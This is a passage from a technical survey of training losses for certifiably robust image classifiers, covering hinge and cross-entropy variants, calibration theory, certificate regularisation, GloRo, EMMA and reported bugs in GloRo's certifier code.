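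*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the manual search with a feedback rule. Multiplying the scores by s has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant of s, so the method adjusts the constant after every epoch. The constant goes down if the network is overconfident on held-out images and up if it is underconfident. The rule settles where the network's confidence matches its accuracy, which gives one reasonable compromise but does not target any particular radius.

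### Whether the lowest loss gives the most robust classifier

Even with a well-chosen threshold, minimising a surrogate loss may not minimise the *robust error*, the share of samples that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation within ε. A surrogate loss is *consistent* for a class of models if driving the average loss to its lowest possible value also minimises the robust error, whatever the distribution of the data. *Calibration* requires the same at each input separately, given the probability of each label there. It is unrelated to the other sense of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

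Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied two-class linear models, f(x) = w·x, with a weight vector of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can lower the margin of such a model by at most ε, so the robust error counts the samples with a margin of ε or less. They proved that no convex loss of the margin, including hinge loss and cross-entropy, is calibrated for these models.

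The proof uses an input whose label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A score within ε of zero is not robust for either label, so the robust error there is 1. A score further from zero is robustly correct half the time, which lowers the error to 0.5. The best classifier therefore scores this input more than ε from zero. But a convex loss, averaged over the two labels, always reaches its minimum at a score of zero. The table shows these averages for ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.2.

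| Score | Robust error | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy | Clipped hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.694 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.698 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.704 | 0.5 |

Hinge loss is the same for a score of zero and a robust score of 0.2, and cross-entropy is slightly lower for zero. The clipped hinge is lower for the robust score because it assigns the same loss to a wrong answer however wrong it is.

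Whether a ramp loss is calibrated also depends on where its slope begins. The usual ramp loss in statistics falls from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1. Its average over the two labels is 0.5 at every score, so it is not calibrated. Bao and colleagues prove that shifting the ramp to the right makes it calibrated if the slope begins less than ε from a margin of zero. The clipped hinge of 2021 has this shape, with a slope that begins exactly at zero.

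*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to other two-class models. In the table, a "worst-case" loss is computed at the most damaging perturbation, as in adversarial training. The results in the first five rows place no restrictions on the data distribution.

| Loss | Models | Calibrated? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
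| Any convex loss | Linear | No | Bao and colleagues |
| Any convex loss | Increasing function of a linear score, plus an offset | No | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Worst-case convex loss | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | No | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Clipped hinge | ReLU of a linear score, plus an unlimited offset | Only if θ exceeds ε | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Worst-case clipped hinge | ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unlimited output weights | Yes | Awasthi and colleagues |
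| Hinge with θ of 1 or more | Linear, if no label probability is close to one half | Yes | Bao and colleagues |

The last row weakens the case against hinge loss, because it shows that hinge is calibrated when every input has a clearly more likely label. Few CIFAR-10 photographs have ambiguous labels, so convexity probably explains little of the failure there.

That row also shows a weakness of calibration. Margins in this setting cannot exceed 1, so a hinge with θ of 1 or more never reaches its flat part, and minimizing it maximizes the average margin. The hinge is still calibrated because calibration is defined for each input separately, without accounting for how raising one margin can lower another.

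The difference appears in a small example where each sample is multiplied by its label, so that a positive score is always correct. Nine in ten samples lie at (0.2, 0.9) and one in ten at (0.2, −0.9). Weights of (1, 0) give every sample a margin of 0.2, so all are certified at ε = 0.1. Weights of about (0.27, 0.96) raise the average margin to 0.75 but misclassify the samples at (0.2, −0.9).

| Loss | All certified | One in ten misclassified |
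|---|---|---|
| Hinge, θ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Hinge, θ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Clipped hinge, θ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

Ordinary hinge loss is lower for the wrong classifier here because its threshold of 1 is unreachable. With a reachable threshold, it is lower for the right classifier, as the clipped version is.

### Why calibration is not enough

Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this by showing that, for linear models, no continuous loss of the margin is consistent on every data distribution, and this includes the clipped hinge. In their proof, they place samples on a disc, label them with a linear classifier and flip some labels with uneven probabilities. They choose these probabilities so that the original classifier still has the lowest robust error, but minimising any continuous loss of the margin selects a different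 one.

Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version of their paper. They also replaced their incorrect definition of calibration. Their main results still held, with minor changes.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that the clipped hinge is consistent under the assumption that some model in the class attains the minimum of the loss. Bao and colleagues note that, for linear models, this assumption also requires a classifier with no robust error. The robust error of certified networks trained on CIFAR-10 is far from zero.

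In practice, the shifted ramp loss had a modest advantage over hinge loss for linear classifiers. Bao and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine MNIST digits. The robust error at a radius of 0.1 averaged 10.3% with the shifted ramp, 11.4% with hinge loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. The gap was wider on artificial data with many ambiguous labels near the boundary, where 1.2% of the points lay within 0.1 of the decision boundary with the ramp and 10.4% with hinge loss.

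### A better minimum that is harder to reach

All these theorems compare the best possible solutions and do not address whether gradient descent finds them. The clipped hinge has a better minimum because it assigns the same loss to every wrong answer, but this constant loss also means that misclassified samples provide no gradient. An ℓ∞-distance net trained on the clipped hinge alone did no better than guessing.

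Adding a little cross-entropy can restore the gradient without moving the minimum. One example is the two-class form of the 2021 mixture with θ = 48/255, s = 20 and the starting weight λ = 0.1, applied to an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. As the score rises from zero to θ, the clipped hinge lowers the average loss by 2.7 per unit of score, while cross-entropy raises it by at most 1.0. The lowest loss is therefore still at θ, as with the clipped hinge alone. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for calibration.

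## Cross-entropy with a margin term for ℓ2 certificates, 2021 to 2022

Many of the problems with hinge loss in ℓ∞-distance nets came from the ℓp-relaxation, which made margins easy to reach early in training but nearly useless. The ℓ2-certified networks of the same years don't have this problem because their layers are orthogonal, or nearly so, from the first training step. A margin above 0.2 therefore guarantees a radius of 36/255 at any point in training. Research on ℓ2 certificates still moved from hinge loss towards cross-entropy with a margin term, although there is much less experimental evidence against hinge loss for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞.

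### Hinge loss on orthogonal convolutions

Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix leaves its length unchanged, so an orthogonal layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and passes gradients back at full size. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal than ordinary layers. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, take an unconstrained matrix B, form A = B − Bᵀ and compute

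Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

which is orthogonal whatever B is. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into many small matrices, one per spatial frequency, and they apply the formula to each of these.

Trockman and Kolter trained with the multi-class hinge loss at θ = √2·L·ε₀ and ε₀ = 0.5. For L = 1, θ is 0.707, the threshold that Li and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. Trockman and Kolter report that hinge loss worked better than cross-entropy but give no figures for the comparison. Their main experiment keeps the loss fixed and changes the convolution.

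In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Sahil Singla, Surbhi Singla and Soheil Feizi trained the same two kinds of convolution with cross-entropy, in networks of a different design. The table gives a rough comparison across the two papers, showing clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. For cross-entropy, it shows the results at the best depth.

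| Convolution | Clean, hinge | Certified, hinge | Clean, cross-entropy | Certified, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' | 75.11 | 58.29 | 74.47 | 58.48 |
| Cayley | 75.33 | 59.16 | 74.30 | 57.99 |

Neither loss is clearly ahead, and differences in networks and training schedules could easily hide a gap of a point or two in either direction. Trockman and Kolter did not report certified accuracy at 72/255 or 108/255, so the comparison covers only the smallest of the usual radii. Their results therefore cannot show whether hinge loss weakens at large radii in ℓ2, as it does in ℓ∞.

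Few samples may have reached the threshold here too. Lai and colleagues list a larger Cayley network that certifies 32.1% of test images at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. If it was trained with the same loss, fewer than a third of test images had the certified radius of 0.5 needed for zero hinge loss. Extrapolating from the smaller radii suggests about a quarter did, which is still far more than the 1.62% of training images in the ℓ∞-distance net.

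The threshold also sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and Trockman and Kolter varied ε₀ to adjust it. They got a similar effect by lowering the network's Lipschitz bound from 1 to 0.85, which raised certified accuracy from 59.16% to 59.99% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.33% to 74.35%. If the threshold stayed at 0.707, lowering the bound has the same effect as raising ε₀ from 0.5 to 0.59, because the network has to reach the same margin with smaller scores.

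### Certificate regularisation

Singla and colleagues' 15-layer baseline, trained with cross-entropy, certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 but only 29.7% at 108/255. They attributed this weakness at large radii to the fading gradient of cross-entropy.

Their first remedy was to subtract every sample's certified radius, margin/√2, from the loss. This put too much weight on misclassified samples, and the radii of the correctly classified ones stayed small. Adding the average margin to cross-entropy had thus brought back a familiar problem. *Certificate regularisation*, the version they kept, leaves misclassified samples out of the new term:

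cross-entropy − γ · max(margin/√2, 0).

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the margin term. At γ = 0.5, each unit of margin gained by a correctly classified sample lowers the loss by an extra 0.354, however large the margin already is. The table uses the two-class form of cross-entropy. A margin of 0.6 is just enough for a certificate at radius 108/255.

| Margin | Cross-entropy pull | Extra pull | Total |
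|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The extra term is the clipped hinge loss of the 2021 repair with a threshold that no sample reaches. A clipped hinge with θ = 2.83 has the same slope of 0.354 between zero and θ, and Lai and colleagues prove that the two losses then differ only by a constant. In their histograms of trained networks, no margin exceeds 2. Two groups working on different norms therefore arrived at nearly the same objective within a few months, but with a different balance between the terms. In the ℓ∞ version, the hinge becomes far stronger than cross-entropy inside a narrow band of margins. In the ℓ2 version, the two have similar strength, so misclassified samples keep a large influence until the end of training.

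The benefit grows with the radius. Singla and colleagues trained networks of eight depths, from 5 to 40 layers, with and without the term. Averaged over the eight, the changes in percentage points were:

| Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.3 |

The smaller gains on CIFAR-100 make sense because these networks classify fewer than half of its test images correctly. If training accuracy was also low, the margin term had fewer correctly classified samples to act on.

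These averages isolate the effect of the loss, but the paper's headline figures also include the effect of a new activation function, a generalisation of MaxMin that reflects pairs of values across a learned line. For the 15-layer network, certified accuracy at 108/255 rose by 5.81 points, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.29. The activation added 1.44 points at 108/255 and 0.73 points of clean accuracy. Certificate regularisation then added 4.37 points at 108/255 and reduced clean accuracy by 1.02.

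A separate test varied γ in the five-layer network, using 5,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set. Figures are in per cent.

| γ | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 42.8 | 26.9 |
| 0.10 | 75.6 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 28.0 |
| 0.25 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 45.4 | 31.9 |
| 0.75 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 33.4 |
| 1.00 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 34.6 |

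γ hardly matters at 36/255, but at 108/255 certified accuracy was still rising at the largest value tested, so the best γ for that radius may be higher than 1. Singla and colleagues chose 0.5 because it lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point. The paper gives γ as 0.5 in the description of training but as 0.1 in the descriptions of the results. The value used was probably 0.5, because the five-layer network gained 4.99 points at 108/255 in the main results, close to the 4.96 in the held-out test for γ = 0.5 and far above the 1.12 for γ = 0.1.

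### Objections to the regulariser

In 2025, Lai and colleagues raised three objections to certificate regularisation.

One criticism of certificate regularisation is that its pull jumps at a margin of zero. In the two-class form, the total pull rises from 0.50 to 0.85 as a sample crosses the decision boundary, so a sample that hovers there keeps switching the extra term on and off. Lai and colleagues plot a loss surface with sharp transitions and expect unstable training. The gradient of ordinary hinge loss also changes abruptly, at θ, and networks train on it without difficulty. But its pull falls as the margin grows, whereas certificate regularisation pulls harder on a sample that has just become correct. Any instability in the original experiments can't have been severe, since the term raised certified accuracy at 108/255 at all eight depths on both datasets.

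They also argue that samples with large margins dominate the gradient. Their plot shows the term's gradient growing without limit as the probability p of the true class approaches 1. The plot is misleading because it measures the gradient with respect to p, while training changes p through the scores. With two classes, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)), and its slope in p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. The slope of p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), so the two factors cancel. The term's gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.354 for every correctly classified sample, however confident the network is.

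The objection still holds in a weaker form, because samples that already have a certificate at every radius of interest continue to compete for the network's limited capacity. The gradient from cross-entropy fades at large margins while the gradient from the extra term does not, so at a margin of 1.5 the extra term supplies about two thirds of the total. There is some evidence for this effect on CIFAR-100, where Lai and colleagues found that adding the term to cross-entropy raised the median certified radius by 7%, from 0.258 to 0.275, but also raised the variance of the radii by 37% and lengthened the upper tail. Much of the added margin seems to have gone to samples that were already far from the boundary.

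The third objection is that the term trades clean accuracy for margin. It does on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy falls by about one point at γ = 0.5 and two points at γ = 1. Lai and colleagues report little or no loss of clean accuracy with their own orthogonal layers. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, adding the term to cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy from 48.5% to 48.4% and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 14.4% to 15.4%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 38.0% to 38.5% and certified accuracy from 10.3% to 11.7%.

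### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

Prach and Lampert's *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) introduced another approach, AOL layers, which rescale each column of a weight matrix by a factor that depends on its overlap with the other columns. The rescaled matrix is always 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, and it is exactly orthogonal if the original columns were at right angles to each other.

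Brau and colleagues describe the accompanying loss as an extension of Lipschitz-margin training, which had used the offset θ alone. Prach and Lampert added a temperature T:

T · log(1 + Σ exp((θ + zᵢ − z_y)/T)), summed over the wrong classes i.

The T in front stops the gradient from growing as the temperature falls. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, the margin that a certificate requires.

At a low temperature this loss becomes hinge loss. With K classes, the loss of Lipschitz-margin training exceeds hinge loss by at most log K. Dividing the exponents by T and multiplying the result by T shrinks that gap to T · log K:

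hinge loss ≤ loss ≤ hinge loss + T · log K.

With ten classes and T = 0.01, the two losses differ by at most 0.023. As T approaches zero, the difference vanishes.

At a very high temperature, minimizing the loss instead maximizes the average margin, as Béthune and colleagues found for cross-entropy with a small multiplier s = 1/T. With two classes, every sample then has the same gradient weight of one half, whatever the offset.

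Between these limits, the temperature T determines how evenly the loss distributes its gradient across samples. With two classes, the size of a sample's gradient with respect to its margin is 1/(1 + e^((margin − θ)/T)), which is 0.5 at any temperature when the margin equals the offset θ. The table compares hinge loss with two temperatures at θ = 0.6, the margin required to certify a radius of 108/255. The last column raises the offset to 2.

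| Sample | Margin | Hinge loss | T = 0.05 | T = 0.75 | T = 0.75, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly misclassified | −0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Just short of a certificate | 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Certified | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

At T = 0.05, the loss gradient is about 3,000 times as large for the misclassified sample as for the certified one. At T = 0.75, the ratio is 2.3. A higher temperature therefore mainly keeps widening margins that have already passed θ, which helps at radii beyond the one θ corresponds to. A higher offset has a similar effect. Unlike the 2021 repair and certificate regularisation, neither setting makes the gradient smaller for misclassified samples than for the others.

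The temperature matters more when there are more classes. If all nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem have the same score, the sum contains nine equal terms, and the loss is the two-class loss with the offset raised by T·log 9. This increase is 0.11 at T = 0.05 and 1.65 at T = 0.75. Real scores are rarely tied, so the true effect is smaller, but a high temperature alone can still push margins well past the nominal offset.

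### What the settings do to accuracy

Brau and colleagues report that a larger temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Béthune and colleagues tested different multipliers and found the same trade-off for cross-entropy without an offset, up to a temperature of 2, the best value they tried for a radius of 108/255.

A larger offset should shift the balance in the same direction. At a low temperature, it is equivalent to a higher hinge threshold, which had that effect in Anil and colleagues' digit classifiers. Lai and colleagues also treat temperature and offset as controls for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

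AOL's results fit this pattern. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks, using figures in per cent that Lai and colleagues collected. CPL is another design with 1-Lipschitz layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CPL, extra large | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| 20 layers with certificate regularisation | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

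All three certify about the same share of images at 36/255. Between 36/255 and 108/255, AOL loses 15 points and the other two lose 27 to 31. Network size can't fully explain this difference, because the CPL network is larger and loses the most. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the layers, so it is uncertain how much of AOL's lead at 108/255 comes from the offset and temperature.

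Later work adopted settings well beyond what a certificate needs. Lai and colleagues tuned temperature and offset around Prach and Lampert's values and chose T = 0.75 and an offset of 2, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.41, more than three times 108/255. No margin in their histograms exceeds 2, so a plain hinge loss with that threshold would reduce to the average margin. Their loss at T = 0.75 comes fairly close to this, as the small differences in the last column of the pull table suggest. Lai and colleagues also multiply the loss by a logit annealing factor, which weakens the pull on samples with large margins.

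## Training targets that adapt to each sample, 2021 to 2024

A fixed offset sets the same target radius for every sample, whether the network misclassifies the sample or has almost certified it. This is true even if training raises ε gradually. EMMA, a loss from 2023, instead sets each sample's target according to how robust that sample already is. It builds on GloRo, a 2021 method that uses the full radius for every sample.

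### An extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification into ordinary classification. Their GloRo nets have one extra class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

z_⊥ = max (zᵢ + ε·K_ij), over all other classes i,

where K_ij limits how fast the gap between the scores of i and j can change per unit of input change. In a network with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, K_ij is at most √2·L, so ε·K_ij plays the part of the threshold θ. If the predicted class scores higher than ⊥, no rival can overtake it within the radius and the prediction is certified.

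No training image has the label ⊥, so cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes penalises uncertified predictions as well as wrong ones. The layers are not 1-Lipschitz by construction, so gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking K as well as by widening margins, as in Lipschitz-margin training. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues report a Lipschitz bound of 15.8, compared with about 12 million for the same architecture under ordinary training.

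The two-class case shows what happens to a sample far from a certificate. If the sample is correctly classified, ⊥ has the wrong class's score plus θ, and the loss is

log(1 + (1 + e^θ) · e^(−margin)),

which behaves much like cross-entropy with a fixed offset. If the sample is misclassified, the predicted class is the wrong one, so ⊥ has the *true* class's score plus θ. The loss becomes

log(1 + e^θ + e^(−margin)).

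Raising the true class's score now also raises the score of ⊥, which cancels part of the benefit. The table uses θ = 2.2, roughly what a bound of 15.8 gives at ε = 36/255. The last column shows how fast the loss falls as θ shrinks, which happens when K shrinks.

| Margin | Pull on margin, fixed offset | Pull on margin, GloRo | Pull on θ, GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
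| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A sample just on the wrong side of the boundary mainly pushes the Lipschitz constant down, which flattens the network but does little to correct the prediction. With more classes, the same thing happens whenever the true class sets the score of ⊥.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a second loss, modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method. It applies cross-entropy to the original classes and adds a penalty on the difference between the class probabilities with and without ⊥. The cross-entropy term corrects misclassified samples independently of ε. The penalty uses the predicted class in place of the true label, so on a misclassified sample it favours a more robust wrong answer.

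On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, GloRo certified 58.4% of test images, about the same as the 58.3% that Li and colleagues reached with hinge loss in 2019. On MNIST at the much larger radius of 1.58, GloRo certified 62.8%, compared with their 56.4%. Hinge loss could explain why GloRo had a clear lead only at the larger radius, but the networks also differed, and the hinge threshold on MNIST was slightly too low for the test radius.

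### EMMA: a working radius for each wrong class

The score of ⊥ depends on only one competing class at a time, so pushing that class's score down can let another class take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that the highest-scoring competing class often changes during training. In the first 100 epochs, it differed from the previous epoch's for more than 30% of images in the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet and for about 10% in CIFAR-10.

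Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, acts on every wrong class at once. For each wrong class i, it first computes

κᵢ = (z_y − zᵢ) / K_yi,

the radius within which the true class y provably stays ahead of i. This is negative if i already scores higher. The *working radius* for that class is κᵢ, limited to the range from 0 to ε:

ε̃ᵢ = min(max(κᵢ, 0), ε).

The loss is cross-entropy with each wrong class's score raised by its own offset:

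−log [ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_y) + Σ exp(zᵢ + ε̃ᵢ·K_yi)) ], summed over the wrong classes i.

This has a different effect on each wrong class depending on its score:

- If the class scores above the true class, its offset is zero, as in plain cross-entropy.
- If the true class leads by less than a certificate requires, the offset equals the lead, so the loss treats the two classes as tied.
- If the true class leads by enough for a certificate, the offset is the full ε·K_yi.

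Training treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the raised score of a "tied" class would reduce to z_y, and that class's own score would drop out of the loss.

EMMA's formula gives every wrong class its own offset, with the full radius for a distant class and less for a close one. Brau and colleagues summarise it differently, as an offset that depends on the runner-up, so that only a close competitor has to meet the large radius.

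Suppose the true class is cat, K is 10 for both rival classes, and ε is 0.14, so the full offset is 1.4. The table compares EMMA with a loss that always uses the full offset, as one photograph goes from having a negative margin to being certified. "Pull on dog" is how strongly the loss pushes the dog score down, and "pull on K" is how fast the loss falls as K shrinks.

| Scores: cat, dog, ship | Working radius: dog, ship | Pull on dog, EMMA | Pull on dog, fixed | Pull on K, EMMA | Pull on K, fixed |
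|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0, 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.011 | 0.130 |
| 1.6, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| 2.4, 1.4, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.067 | 0.092 |
| 3.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies the cat as a dog. Both losses push the dog score down hard, but the fixed offset pushes K down about 12 times as hard as EMMA does. As the cat's lead grows, so do the working radii, and the two losses converge. In the last row, the photograph has a certified radius of 0.20 and the losses are identical. EMMA therefore mostly avoids lowering K for samples that the network can't yet classify correctly.

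Lipschitz-margin training had already adapted each sample's offset to its margin in 2018. EMMA extends this by using a separate offset for every wrong class and a separate Lipschitz constant for every pair of classes.

EMMA also kept the common schedule for ε. Hu and colleagues started training at a tenth of the test radius, raised ε linearly to twice the test radius by the halfway point, and held it there. For a test at 36/255, the working radius could grow to 72/255. As in ℓ∞-distance nets, the training target was well above what certification requires.

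### Comparison with a fixed margin

The most direct test of the idea behind EMMA is to require the full radius for every sample and change nothing else. Hu and colleagues did this and found that the fixed margin restricted the Lipschitz constant more than EMMA did. Networks underfitted unless the researchers weakened the data augmentation or lowered the training ε, and those changes could cause overfitting instead. The gap between clean and certified accuracy was larger than with EMMA, and overall performance was worse. The paper describes this comparison only in words, so the size of EMMA's benefit is unknown.

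Its published figures compare EMMA with GloRo's TRADES-style loss. The table shows results, in per cent, at a radius of 36/255 for an ordinary convolutional network and for LiResNet, the architecture introduced in the same paper. Both networks have 12 layers or blocks in their main part.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
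| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

The last figure appears as 30.3 elsewhere in the paper. With either figure, the gain in LiResNet grows with the number of classes, from 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 to between 1.2 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, which supports the explanation that rival classes change. But EMMA also lowers clean accuracy by two to four points on the two datasets with many classes. Some of the gain may therefore come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, which a heavier penalty in the TRADES-style loss might also have achieved.

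These comparisons all use the smallest of the usual ℓ2 radii, so they don't show whether an adaptive target helps more at 108/255, where a full-radius target would be harder to meet.

### How much came from the architecture

A residual block adds its input x to the output g(x) of a small network. The usual Lipschitz bound for the block is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, which is exact only if a change in x and the resulting change in g(x) can point in the same direction when g stretches the change most. LiResNet uses a single convolution for g and applies the activation function after the sum. Everything before the activation is then one linear map, so LiResNet can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly instead of adding two bounds.

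With EMMA in both cases, replacing the convolutional network by LiResNet raises certified accuracy by 7.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. The change of loss is worth far less. But the 12-layer convolutional network is a weak baseline because it does worse than a shallower one:

| Layers or blocks | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-10, LiResNet | CIFAR-100, convolutional | CIFAR-100, LiResNet |
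|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| 18 | did not converge | 66.6 | did not converge | 38.0 |

When each design uses its best depth, the architecture adds 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, which is still more than EMMA adds on each dataset. Adding images from a diffusion model helped about as much as the architecture, raising a wider LiResNet from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.6% to 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

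The same combination certified 35.0% of ImageNet's validation images at 36/255, which Hu and colleagues describe as the first deterministic result on that dataset. Large numbers of classes remained a problem even with EMMA. When they trained for a radius of 1 on subsets of ImageNet, going from 100 classes to 1,000 cut clean and certified accuracy by about 30%, whereas an ordinary network lost about 10% of its clean accuracy.

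Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, kept the 12-block, 512-channel LiResNet and used GloRo to control its convolutions, as before. They used the Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorisation, to make the dense layers near the output orthogonal, then added eight more such layers with 2,048 neurons each. They also switched to a better diffusion model and used a separate classifier to discard the 20% of generated images that matched their labels least well.

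On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 70.0% to 78.1%, and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 87.0%. At 108/255 the new network certified 53.5%, compared with 51.3% for SLL, a large network with 1-Lipschitz residual layers. The search focused on architecture, control of the Lipschitz constant and data, so the eight-point improvement is weak evidence about which loss is best.

### Distance in input space

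Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, applied the adaptive idea to the certified radius itself. For a correctly classified sample, they compute

R = min (z_y − zᵢ) / L_yi, over the wrong classes i,

where L_yi is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the scores of y and i. R is the smallest of EMMA's κ values and a proven lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Unlike cross-entropy, R does not improve when training merely multiplies all the scores by a constant.

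The loss is cross-entropy plus λ·g(R), where g is a decreasing function. The extra term applies only to correctly classified samples. This prioritizes samples close to the decision boundary, as MMA training had done without a certificate.

The minimum involves only one rival, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

−(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · (z_y − zᵢ)/L_yi), summed over the wrong classes i.

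The smooth version is never larger than R, and it is smaller by at most log(K − 1)/t for K classes. If the cat is 0.10 from the boundary with dog and 0.22 from the boundary with ship, R is 0.10. At t = 20 the smooth version is 0.096, and about 8% of its gradient goes to the ship boundary.

A loose bound on L_yi would make R too small and the regulariser too strong, so the method also tightens the bound. Because the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the method can split the function into half its input, which is linear, and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. It merges the linear part with the surrounding layers before taking any norms, so only the remainder needs a worst-case bound. On the paper's MNIST network, this cut the average constant for a pair of classes from 266 to 64. The looser bound certified barely 1% of test digits on the same network at a radius of 1.58.

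| Dataset | ε | GloRo, clean | GloRo, certified | Fazlyab and colleagues, clean | Fazlyab and colleagues, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 96.3 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 |

The GloRo figures come from Leino and colleagues. Fazlyab and colleagues list only 50.1% for GloRo on MNIST, perhaps from a version with ReLU activations, and claim a lead of 7.5 points over the best earlier method. The lead over GloRo's own published result is 0.6 points. The gain on CIFAR-10 is substantial, but these figures don't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the tighter bound. On Tiny-ImageNet the method trails GloRo by more than four points, although the paper calls the result on par with the best. The method's clean accuracy there is only 24%, so the regulariser may have had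 too few correctly classified samples to work on.

### Unsound certificates in GloRo's reference code

Every certified accuracy in this line of work depends on a correct upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the code that Leino and colleagues had released:

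- When a layer's weights were very small, an error in rescaling made the estimated constant too low.
- When all classes had exactly the same score, the code certified the prediction at any radius.
- For extremely small weights, rounding could reduce the estimated constant to zero.

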